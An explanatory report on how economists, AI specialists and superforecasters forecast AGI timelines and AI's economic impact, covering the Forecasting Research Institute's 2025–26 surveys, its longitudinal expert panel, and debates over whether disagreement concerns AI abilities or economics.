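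Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered an experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, in June 2026. They planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three videos, on how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated topic in economics. They would then ask participants about the labour market, incomes and government policy. The registration contains no results and does not list AGI dates as an outcome.

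### A researcher who tried to automate their own job

No experiment has recorded how using AI changes when forecasters expect AGI. The closest substitute is Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), one researcher's detailed account of trying AI on real work and then forecasting dates. The researcher chose three tasks that Epoch staff had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get the best available agents to do it. The researcher judged each result by whether they would actually use it.

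| Task | What happened in early 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model | It worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small errors that rewriting it was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
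| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | One agent struggled to copy and paste, and another invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The copying task shows how using AI models can push a forecast date back. The task takes the researcher about two hours. The best models at the time had a time horizon of around six hours on METR's software tasks, so someone who knew only that figure might have expected an agent to do the task already. But Epoch AI notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, which cuts six hours to between 4 and 9 minutes. At two doublings a year, reaching two hours takes roughly two to two and a half years. That gives a date between the end of 2027 and the summer of 2028, which is consistent with the researcher's own guess of mid-2028.

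The researcher was surprised by which tasks were difficult for the agents. Writing the article seemed easier than building the website, but the website got the earlier date. AI is often good at what people find hard and bad at what they find easy, a pattern that people who work on AI call Moravec's paradox.

The researcher also did not expect to lose the job once AI could do all three tasks. If Claude learned to write better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The researcher argues that people who reduce a job to one task and forecast when AI will do that task tend to predict dates that are too early. The researcher guessed that the job would last a handful of years beyond 2029.

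This is one person's account of tasks chosen to be difficult for AI. The researcher didn't record any forecasts before trying the agents, so we can't tell whether the experience moved the researcher's forecasts earlier or later. An economist could easily test this by writing down a date for each of three tasks, spending an hour on each with a frontier model, and then writing down the dates again.

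### Why use can lengthen a timeline

Using AI models can lead people who overestimate them to expect AGI later, and these people may include some economists. For example, the economists who forecast the result of METR's first trial overestimated how much AI would help. Whether a forecaster's date moves earlier or later also depends on what they try first and how they interpret the results.

People tend to judge AI as if it were a person. In the lab experiments in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), participants predicted which mathematics problems ChatGPT would get right. They relied heavily on how hard the problems are for people, which was unrelated to ChatGPT's success, and they could keep making this mistake after seeing many of its answers. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a related error, in which people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even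 after seeing evidence that they were not.

Suppose an economist thinks it equally likely that AGI will arrive within ten years and that it will take longer, and asks a frontier model to move some footnotes from one program to another. The economist assumes that if AGI were that close, today's AI would fail at such a simple chore only 10 percent of the time, and otherwise 50 percent of the time. The model fails. The probability of AGI within ten years then falls from 50 percent to

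0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 17 percent.

If the economist had started with a difficult proof, and thought success was five times as likely if AGI is close, a correct answer would have raised their probability that AGI is close to 83 percent. The economist could have reached either forecast with the same model on the same afternoon, depending on which task they tried first. If AI is in fact just as likely to get footnotes wrong whether AGI is near or far, the failure should not have changed the forecast.

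The way people work with a model also affects their beliefs about AI. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment with Microsoft's Copilot in which participants who had to follow a prescribed way of using it held less favourable beliefs about AI after the first task than those who did not, by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers attribute this to friction in the task. All the participants used the same product, so an economist who struggles with an unfamiliar coding tool could easily blame the AI for the difficulty of learning the tool.

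Heavy use can also change what a forecaster thinks AGI requires, as it did for Patel. The Epoch AI researcher likewise found that publishing an article involves skills that writing one does not. In the earlier formula, use can raise a forecaster's estimates of both the present horizon, *H*, and the required one, *R*. If horizons double twice a year, a user who finds that AI can handle tasks twice as long as they thought should move their date six months earlier. If the same user also concludes that AGI has to handle tasks four times as long as they had assumed, that adds a year, so their date ends up six months later than it was before they tried AI.

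## The 2025–26 survey of economists

By the winter of 2025–26, economists had almost as high expectations of AI capabilities by 2030 as AI specialists did, but economists still forecast fairly ordinary economic growth. These forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. The survey had separate questions about how capable AI will become and what effect capable AI will have on the economy. Trying a frontier model gives people direct evidence about AI's capabilities, but much less about its economic effects.

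### Who took part

The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers from American think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The Forecasting Research Institute combined the company and policy groups into one group of 52 AI specialists.

Of the economists, 43 worked on growth and technology and 24 on AI. The institute also invited Nobel laureates and other prominent economists, but only two of them were in the sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the underrepresented groups.

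The researchers could not correct for participants' interest in AI. About 3 percent of the invited experts finished the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. An economist who thinks AI is overhyped has little reason to spend that long on it, so the economists who took part may have followed and used AI more than their colleagues. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part, suggests the opposite bias among AI company employees. A list of 2,209 names produced only 30 participants, and perhaps only those who had seen the least impact from AI took the time. If both suspicions are right, the survey understates the gap between economists and AI specialists.

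### Whether economists still expected less of AI

Participants read descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. It writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems in new ways.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
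- **Rapid progress:** No freelance programmer can outperform AI, which can also write a prize-worthy novel and run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can do housework in any home in the world.

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not anyone was using it. Participants then gave the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match. The first column below gives each group's average, and the others show the spread of individual answers.

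| Group | Moderate or rapid | Rapid (median) | Rapid (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 10% | 7% to 20% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 15% | 5% to 20% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 10% | 5% to 15% |
| General public | 59% | 19% | 5% to 25% |

On average, economists gave the rapid progress scenario a 14 percent chance. It is the only scenario that clearly describes AI that outperforms people at most cognitive work, and it requires more than AGI because it also includes very capable robots.

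Economists' timelines were therefore little longer than AI specialists', at least up to 2030. The medians differ slightly more than the averages. The median economist gave slow progress a 38 percent chance, and the median AI specialist gave it 30 percent. Because the samples were small and the answers varied widely, the true difference between the groups' averages could be about ten points in either direction. Superforecasters were still the most sceptical group, but they were much closer to the specialists than in the 2022 tournament.

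This agreement may not extend beyond 2030. The researchers did not ask when AGI would arrive, and two people who agree about 2030 could still differ, with one expecting AGI in 2033 and the other in 2060. The questionnaire may also have made the groups' answers more similar. Before answering, everyone read the results of a June 2025 survey, in which experts on average expected 30 percent of such a panel to choose slow progress, 48 percent moderate and 22 percent rapid. An economist without a firm opinion could have just adjusted those figures a little.

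The survey also cannot show whether using AI had brought economists closer to the specialists, because the questionnaire did not ask which AI systems participants used or how often. The closest it came was a five-question quiz on the current state of AI. One question asked for the best AI's time horizon, as measured by METR, and the correct answer was "a few hours". Another asked what share of software developers use AI. Someone could do well on this quiz by reading the news, without ever using a chatbot, and a person who programs with Claude Code all day could easily get the question about developers wrong. Participants also forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist, but that question was about the country, not their own work.

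### Capable AI and modest growth

The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, compared with 2.4 percent in the five years before the survey. Participants also forecast growth under each scenario. These are the medians for 2045–2049:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
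| AI specialists | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

When both groups assumed the same rapid progress, AI specialists still forecast 1.8 percentage points more growth than economists. Assuming rapid progress raised economists' own forecast only 1 point above their overall forecast, so convincing them that the rapid scenario was certain would not close the gap with specialists who assumed the same.

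Economists mostly explained their modest forecasts by how long new technology takes to spread. One wrote that it took 50 years for the median manufacturing company to switch to electricity. This economist expected AI to spread faster, but thought companies would still need time to reorganise and deal with regulation.

Economists could have signed the July 2026 statement without changing their forecasts. Fortune (2026) quotes its warning that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and its claim that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. An economist who gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance could agree that it "may" happen.

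### Separating two kinds of disagreement

The researchers wanted to know whether economists' growth forecasts differed because the economists disagreed about AI's progress or about its economic effects. They pooled all the forecasts into one distribution and divided its variance, a measure of spread, into parts. They illustrated the method with two imaginary forecasters, each of whose uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 points otherwise.

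| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Averaging the two forecasters gives a 25 percent chance of rapid progress. Forecaster A supplies four-fifths of that probability, so average growth in the rapid scenario is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6 percent. By the same method, average growth without rapid progress is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24 percent.

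The variance that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen is then

0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² ≈ 5.39.

Part of this variance comes from disagreement about AI. To isolate that part, the researchers give both forecasters the same average growth figure for each scenario but keep each forecaster's own probabilities. A would then expect growth of 4.38 percent and B 2.78 percent, and the variance of those two numbers is 0.65. The other 4.74 comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

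Disagreement about economics is how far A and B differ once the scenario is fixed, which is by 2 points if progress is rapid and 0.4 points if not:

0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 2² + 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4² ≈ 0.19.

Each forecaster's uncertainty within the scenarios adds 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² ≈ 0.47, bringing the total to about 6.05. The next table shows each part as a share of the total, alongside the Forecasting Research Institute's results for the real economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029.

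| Source of variance | A and B | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |

A and B disagree mainly about AI, while the real economists disagreed almost entirely about its effects. The pattern was the same for every outcome the researchers analysed. These are the shares of variance due to each kind of disagreement among economists:

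| Outcome | AI progress, 2030 | Economic effects, 2030 | AI progress, 2050 | Economic effects, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 19.4% |
| Labour force participation | 0.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% | 39.7% |
| Median household income | 0.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 32.1% |
| Unemployment | 0.2% | 15.3% | 0.1% | 25.3% |
| Wealth inequality | 0.5% | 13.8% | 0.1% | 19.0% |

AI specialists, superforecasters and the public showed the same pattern.

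Economists disagreed about how fast AI will improve. The middle half of their answers put the chance of slow progress between 17 and 60 percent. The shares for AI progress are tiny because economists thought the pace of AI would make little difference to the economy. If one economist gives rapid progress a 7 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent, and both think it would add 1 point to growth, their growth forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. Economists differed much more about growth in the rapid scenario, where the middle half of forecasts for 2025–2029 ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. So these results are compatible with wide disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

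The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Participants gave a full range of growth forecasts only for the rapid scenario and overall, so the researchers treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario. Two economists who disagreed about which of these was more likely would seem to disagree about economics. For 2025–2029 the error is probably small, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. A rough correction moves about 1 percent of the total variance from economics to AI, which still leaves disagreement about economics around ten times as large as disagreement about AI.

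### Cunningham's case that the dispute is about AI

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." The published forecasts make this plausible. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, from 0.07 to 30 percentage points, and they rest on very different assumptions about what AI can do. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate is the lowest, assumes that AI will affect only 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, because it can help with 20 percent of tasks and only 23 percent of those will be profitable to automate. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18 percent a year by assuming that AI can do every task within 20 years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also begins its explanation of the gap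 between Acemoglu and Korinek with the question of which jobs AI can automate.

These forecasts can't settle the matter because each used different assumptions about AI. Nobody knows what Acemoglu's model would have produced with Korinek's assumptions about AI, or the reverse. Acemoglu's 23 percent is also partly a judgement about whether automation would be profitable. In the survey, by contrast, the same people forecast growth under the same descriptions of AI, and they still disagreed. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Charles Jones, an economist who studies growth, accepts that AI's abilities have grown very rapidly and will continue to, but still expects only a modest boost to growth in the medium term.

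Economists often say that growth will stay modest because some essential tasks will still need people and will hold everything else back. Cunningham's (2026) best reply is that if AI can really replace human labour, there can be no such tasks, so anyone who expects them is describing a world before AGI. He also doesn't think slow adoption would restrain growth for long. Suppose AI doubles the economy's potential output every year. After five years, potential output is 32 times the starting level. If businesses then close just 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output in a year, they add 0.035 × 31 ≈ 1.1 times the original output, which more than doubles the economy.

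Cunningham is right that this follows from his assumptions, but economists can reject the assumption that potential output doubles every year. The AI in the survey's rapid scenario also can't do everything. Part of the dispute is about how to classify the same belief. If an economist forecasts 3.5 percent because a few tasks will still need people, Cunningham would call that a belief about AI's limits, while the survey's method counts it as a belief about economics.

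The scenarios end in 2030, which is a more serious problem for the survey's conclusion about 2050. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 whichever scenario came true in 2030, with only the timing differing. Bayesian Investor likewise expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s after either moderate or rapid progress, and forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. Someone who thinks AI will stall in 2031 could choose the same scenario for 2030 and forecast 2.5 percent. The two forecasters would disagree about AI's abilities in the 2030s, but the method would attribute their whole disagreement to economics. Bayesian Investor adds that abilities and adoption are hard to separate over such long periods, because capable AI could start and run new companies instead of being adopted by existing ones.

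The figures for 2030 mostly avoid this problem but have another. The growth question covered the period up to the *beginning* of 2030, while the scenarios described AI at the *end* of that year. An economist who expected extremely capable AI to arrive in mid-2030 could reasonably not change their growth forecast, which would make beliefs about AI seem to matter less to growth forecasts than they do. Still, even Bayesian Investor, who thinks many of the survey's forecasts are too low by a factor of about ten, finds it plausible that most of the disagreement about 2030 concerns how fast AI will spread.

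The survey therefore supports the institute's conclusion fairly well for the next few years, but does not rule out Cunningham's view for 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that showing past growth rates next to each question may also have kept forecasts close to historical norms.

### Cowen, who thought AGI had arrived

Tyler Cowen, who urged other economists to pay for the best models, uses AI daily and believes that AGI is here and that the economy will change slowly. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, he called it "AGI, seriously" and named 16 April as AGI day. A year later, Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* described the survey's modest forecasts as the best estimates we would have for some time. Cowen picked out a line from the survey's announcement that attributed 5.2 percent of the variance to disagreement about AI's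 abilities, but most of that share is each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

Marcus objected that Cowen had called o3 AGI by relying on "I know it when I see it". He also said Cowen had ignored existing definitions, such as AI that can do anything cognitive a human can, and had not explained why o3 qualified when earlier models did not. In one test Marcus cites, o3 got only about 87 percent of integer additions right, while a pocket calculator would get them all right. Mollick, usually an enthusiast, thought o3 was at best "jagged" AGI, much better at some tasks than others.

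Marcus has the stronger argument if AGI means matching people across most cognitive work. That makes Cowen's view weaker evidence that someone can expect both AGI and slow economic change. If o3 counts as AGI, AGI can be a useful but unreliable assistant, which few people would expect to transform the economy. The survey is stronger evidence because its economists forecast growth of only 3.5 percent in a world where AI can run a film studio.

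Cowen's enthusiasm also doesn't show that using AI shortened his timeline, since he was already recommending AI to others before o3 came out. But he is an example of a heavy user who thinks AGI has already arrived and still doesn't expect rapid economic change.

### What using AI would change

Suppose that a month with a frontier model triples an economist's probability of rapid progress from 14 to 42 percent, with all of the increase coming from slow progress. With the economists' median forecasts for each scenario, expected growth in 2045–2049 rises by

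0.28 × (3.5 − 2.0) ≈ 0.4 percentage points a year.

This economist would have changed their mind about AI dramatically but would still expect growth of only about 3 percent, which is also the AI specialists' median overall forecast.

The survey's answers show a similarly weak link between expected AI progress and growth forecasts. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability tended to forecast only slightly more growth than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. In February 2026, the institute put some of the same questions to a separate panel, whose median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in this survey. The median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5 percent in both, though the panel's forecast for 2045–2049 was half a percentage point higher. Because the respondents were different, the comparison doesn't show how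 an economist's growth forecast changes when they come to see rapid progress as more likely.

A modest growth forecast is weak evidence that an economist has a long AGI timeline or has never used a frontier model. A researcher who tested the exposure hypothesis by giving economists access to AI and then asking them about growth could easily find no effect, even if every participant now expected AGI ten years sooner.

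Using frontier models could still affect economists' growth forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, economists agreed that AI could contribute most to growth by speeding up scientific research. An economist who watches an AI agent do a week of their own research in an afternoon might expect that contribution to be larger. But they would learn little about how quickly hospitals or building firms will reorganise around AI. They might also misjudge how much the agent was helping them, as the developers in METR's first trial did with their AI tools.

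## A panel of forecasters questioned repeatedly since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same group of people, including economists and superforecasters, about AI roughly every month since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. By spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's impact by about twice as much as its experts had, and they expected AGI slightly sooner. But the institute does not appear to have recorded which AI models the panellists use, so its surveys can't show whether using them changed the forecasts.

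### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute plans to run the panel for at least three years, and pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for each full year.

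Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions. Some ask for the probability of an event, and others for the median, 25th percentile and 75th percentile of a quantity, such as AI's score on a benchmark. Panellists see past figures and the exact rules for settling each question, and can win prizes for accuracy and for good written rationales. In the first three waves, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44, and the median member of the public 29.

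The experts who joined differed from those invited. For example, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14 percent of invitees, and 8 percent worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18 percent of invitees. Murphy and colleagues corrected for these differences and for age, experience, education, gender and continent, but not for AI use. These corrections barely changed the results.

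In the first three waves, economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers gave very similar forecasts. The institute counted 32 statistically significant differences in 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, and chance alone would produce about 20. However, the institute looked for economists who publish on AI or attend AI conferences, so those on the panel were not typical of their profession.

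Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts on 69 percent of forecasts, expected less progress on 26 percent, and expected more on 4 percent. For example, they expected driverless cars to provide 8 percent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while experts expected 20 percent. In a rare exception from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45 percent of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25 percent. So when the panel began, there was already little difference between superforecasters and experts for the exposure hypothesis to explain, at least on questions about the next 15 years.

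### The same forecasters nine months later

In summer 2025, the institute asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, an American election forecaster. On this scale, credit cards are a level 7 technology, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. Panellists gave a probability for each level. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in Wave 8, they answered the question again. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, and also reported the public's change:

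| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 points, the clearest convergence in any of the institute's studies of AI. In 2025, the superforecasters most often chose a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, as the most likely level, but by 2026 they most often chose a "technology of the century", like electricity.

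Three-quarters of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, 15 percent raised it by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point. These shares imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If about 50 of the 264 were superforecasters, the 0.19-point difference between the two groups' changes has a standard error of about 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance. The rise within each group is about three standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

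This question measures how much forecasters expect AI to change society, not when they expect AGI to arrive. A superforecaster could have raised their answer because they now expect AGI sooner, or because they expect the same AI to have a larger effect on society. It was also the first question the panel had repeated, so there is no similar measure of how the forecasters' expected AGI dates have changed.

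### When they expect AGI

In Wave 8, panellists did forecast a date for AGI. They gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this if it happened. AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms professionals in the top 10% at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

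Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they leave out the 20 percent chance that it won't. Together, the experts' medians imply a 40 percent chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050. That chance reaches 50 percent around 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5 percent. Superforecasters likewise gave about a 40 percent chance by 2047. In the 2022 tournament, they had given 20.5 percent by 2050, although the definition was different.

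Superforecasters therefore expected AGI three years sooner than experts did but still expected slightly less impact from AI by 2040.

The same wave included two questions about METR's time horizon, measured at an 80 percent success rate instead of the usual 50 percent. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Group | Horizon by end of 2026 | Year the horizon reaches 8 hours |
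|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. For the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, it would have to double about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours around September 2027. For it to reach eight hours in 2030 instead, the doubling time would have to rise to between two and three years as soon as 2026 ended. The superforecasters' answers imply a much milder slowdown.

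The panel's questions include past figures, and the groups made similar forecasts for the end of 2026. Their different dates for reaching eight hours must therefore come from different views of how long fast progress would last, rather than different impressions of what AI could do that spring. How long progress will last is harder to learn from using a model.

Two later waves asked about AI's dangers and benefits. In Wave 9, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Experts gave 62 percent and the public 35 percent. Superforecasters evidently take some AI risks seriously, but this disaster is far smaller than the ones they thought very unlikely in 2022.

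Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, came closest to asking about panellists' own use of AI. Panellists estimated how much an average American chatbot user would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median answer for 2026 was about $450 among both experts and superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Asking panellists how much they themselves would need would have given a rough measure of how much each one relies on AI.

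### Why superforecasters changed more

If the superforecasters really did change more, that may be partly because they started lower and had more room to rise. But the public started even lower and hardly changed.

Superforecasters may also have moved towards the experts on purpose. The institute publishes each wave's results, so panellists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. A good forecaster who learns that several hundred specialists expect more of AI might sensibly raise their own forecast, even without new experience of AI. By spring 2026, superforecasters' probabilities for the different levels of impact were almost identical to the experts'.

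A benchmark result gave both groups a reason to revise their forecasts. In Wave 4, late in 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems. Each of the best earlier models had solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. Even so, panellists competing for accuracy prizes had just seen AI reach the median expert forecast for 2030 five years early.

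Of the three groups, superforecasters spend the most time on each survey and changed their forecasts the most, while the public spends the least time and changed its forecasts the least. Three groups are far too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if people revise their forecasts by looking things up.

AI has also become good at forecasting, which gives superforecasters an unusual reason to notice it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one system that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close,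 citing AI's results in forecasting competitions and its solutions to open mathematics problems.

His case resembles what the exposure hypothesis predicts, since he worked with AI in the field he knows best and came to think more of it. But he published this in August 2026, after Wave 8, and gave public results as his reasons. Good Judgment, the company that supplied the panel's superforecasters, was less impressed. In February, it objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary of Wave 5 had left out the nuance in the superforecasters' views, and it argued for combining superforecasters with AI.

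The panellists' written rationales might reveal whether their own use of AI influenced them. In Wave 2, panellists forecast whether AI would help to solve one of the great open problems in mathematics. Those who thought it likely cited a prediction by the head of Google DeepMind, AI's gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and its progress on benchmarks. Those who thought it unlikely cited slow past progress on the problems and the need for new concepts. These reasons mostly come from reading rather than from using AI. But a forecaster who used a frontier model every day might still cite a benchmark, because it is easier to defend to a judge than a personal impression.

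### What the scenario question measured

The panel's first wave also introduced the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 that the institute later used in its survey of economists. Critics raised two objections.

One objection was that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It had robots unloading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, which users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect until 2032. Someone who expected AI to stall had no option that described their view. One of the researchers replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, so anything slower than the slow scenario would count as slow. The researcher added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

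That reply makes the question answerable, but the question can still miss the kind of change that the exposure hypothesis predicts. An economist who expected AI to stall, then tried a frontier model and came to expect a capable assistant by 2030, could answer "slow" both times.

The other, more serious objection was that panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than giving the probability of each scenario. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

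Panellists with different expectations could all answer 23 percent. One might be sure that 23 percent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and so think it has no chance of winning a majority. Another might see a 23 percent chance of progress so dramatic that everyone chooses it, and otherwise expect nobody to. A third might see a 46 percent chance that exactly half the panel chooses it, and otherwise expect nobody to.

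A blogger called titotal convinced the Forecasting Research Institute that this was an error. The institute had corrected its report by early December 2025, and it also changed its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, according to the comments there. In the corrected wording, the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't affect the panel's forecasts of AGI dates, AI's impact or time horizons, which came from other questions.

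### The forecast on the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous mathematics problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In August and September 2025, panellists estimated the probability that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it.

AI solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. One way to score the panel is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. If the Riemann proof counts from the month it appeared, the median expert's scores are:

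| Deadline | Median expert's forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |

The first two scores are poor, and a quarter of the experts did much better by giving at least a 50 percent chance by 2030. But some low forecasts were partly due to the prize rules, which require at least two years to pass after a solution is published. Panellists who thought the question depended on the award considered the early dates almost impossible. If the question did depend on the award, the 2027 forecast would get an excellent score of 0.01, because a proof from November 2026 could not win the prize before late 2028.

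Economists, computer scientists, superforecasters and the public all gave similar forecasts, so the result is also little help in deciding which group to trust. Using AI more would not clearly have improved the forecasts. One specialist wrote in 2025 that current models did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". That was a reasonable description of the models available, but it led to a forecast that was much too low.

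AI researchers' forecasts had been even less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

### Todd's ranking of forecasters

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when leaders promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been a good forecast.

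These are some of the forecasts that AI beat or had nearly reached:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
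| Share of US work done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most forecasters were right that AI had not yet had a large effect on economic growth or employment. As in the economists' survey, people could badly misjudge AI's abilities without misjudging its effect on the economy.

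The ranking deserves some caution. Panellists gave numbers under fixed rules, but company leaders mostly made public statements, so Todd had to judge what would count as their coming true. Many of the leaders' boldest predictions, of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, were not yet due. AI also improved faster than expected on nearly every measure in the table, which favoured the most optimistic forecasters. If progress had stalled in 2025, the same forecasts would probably have ranked in the reverse order.

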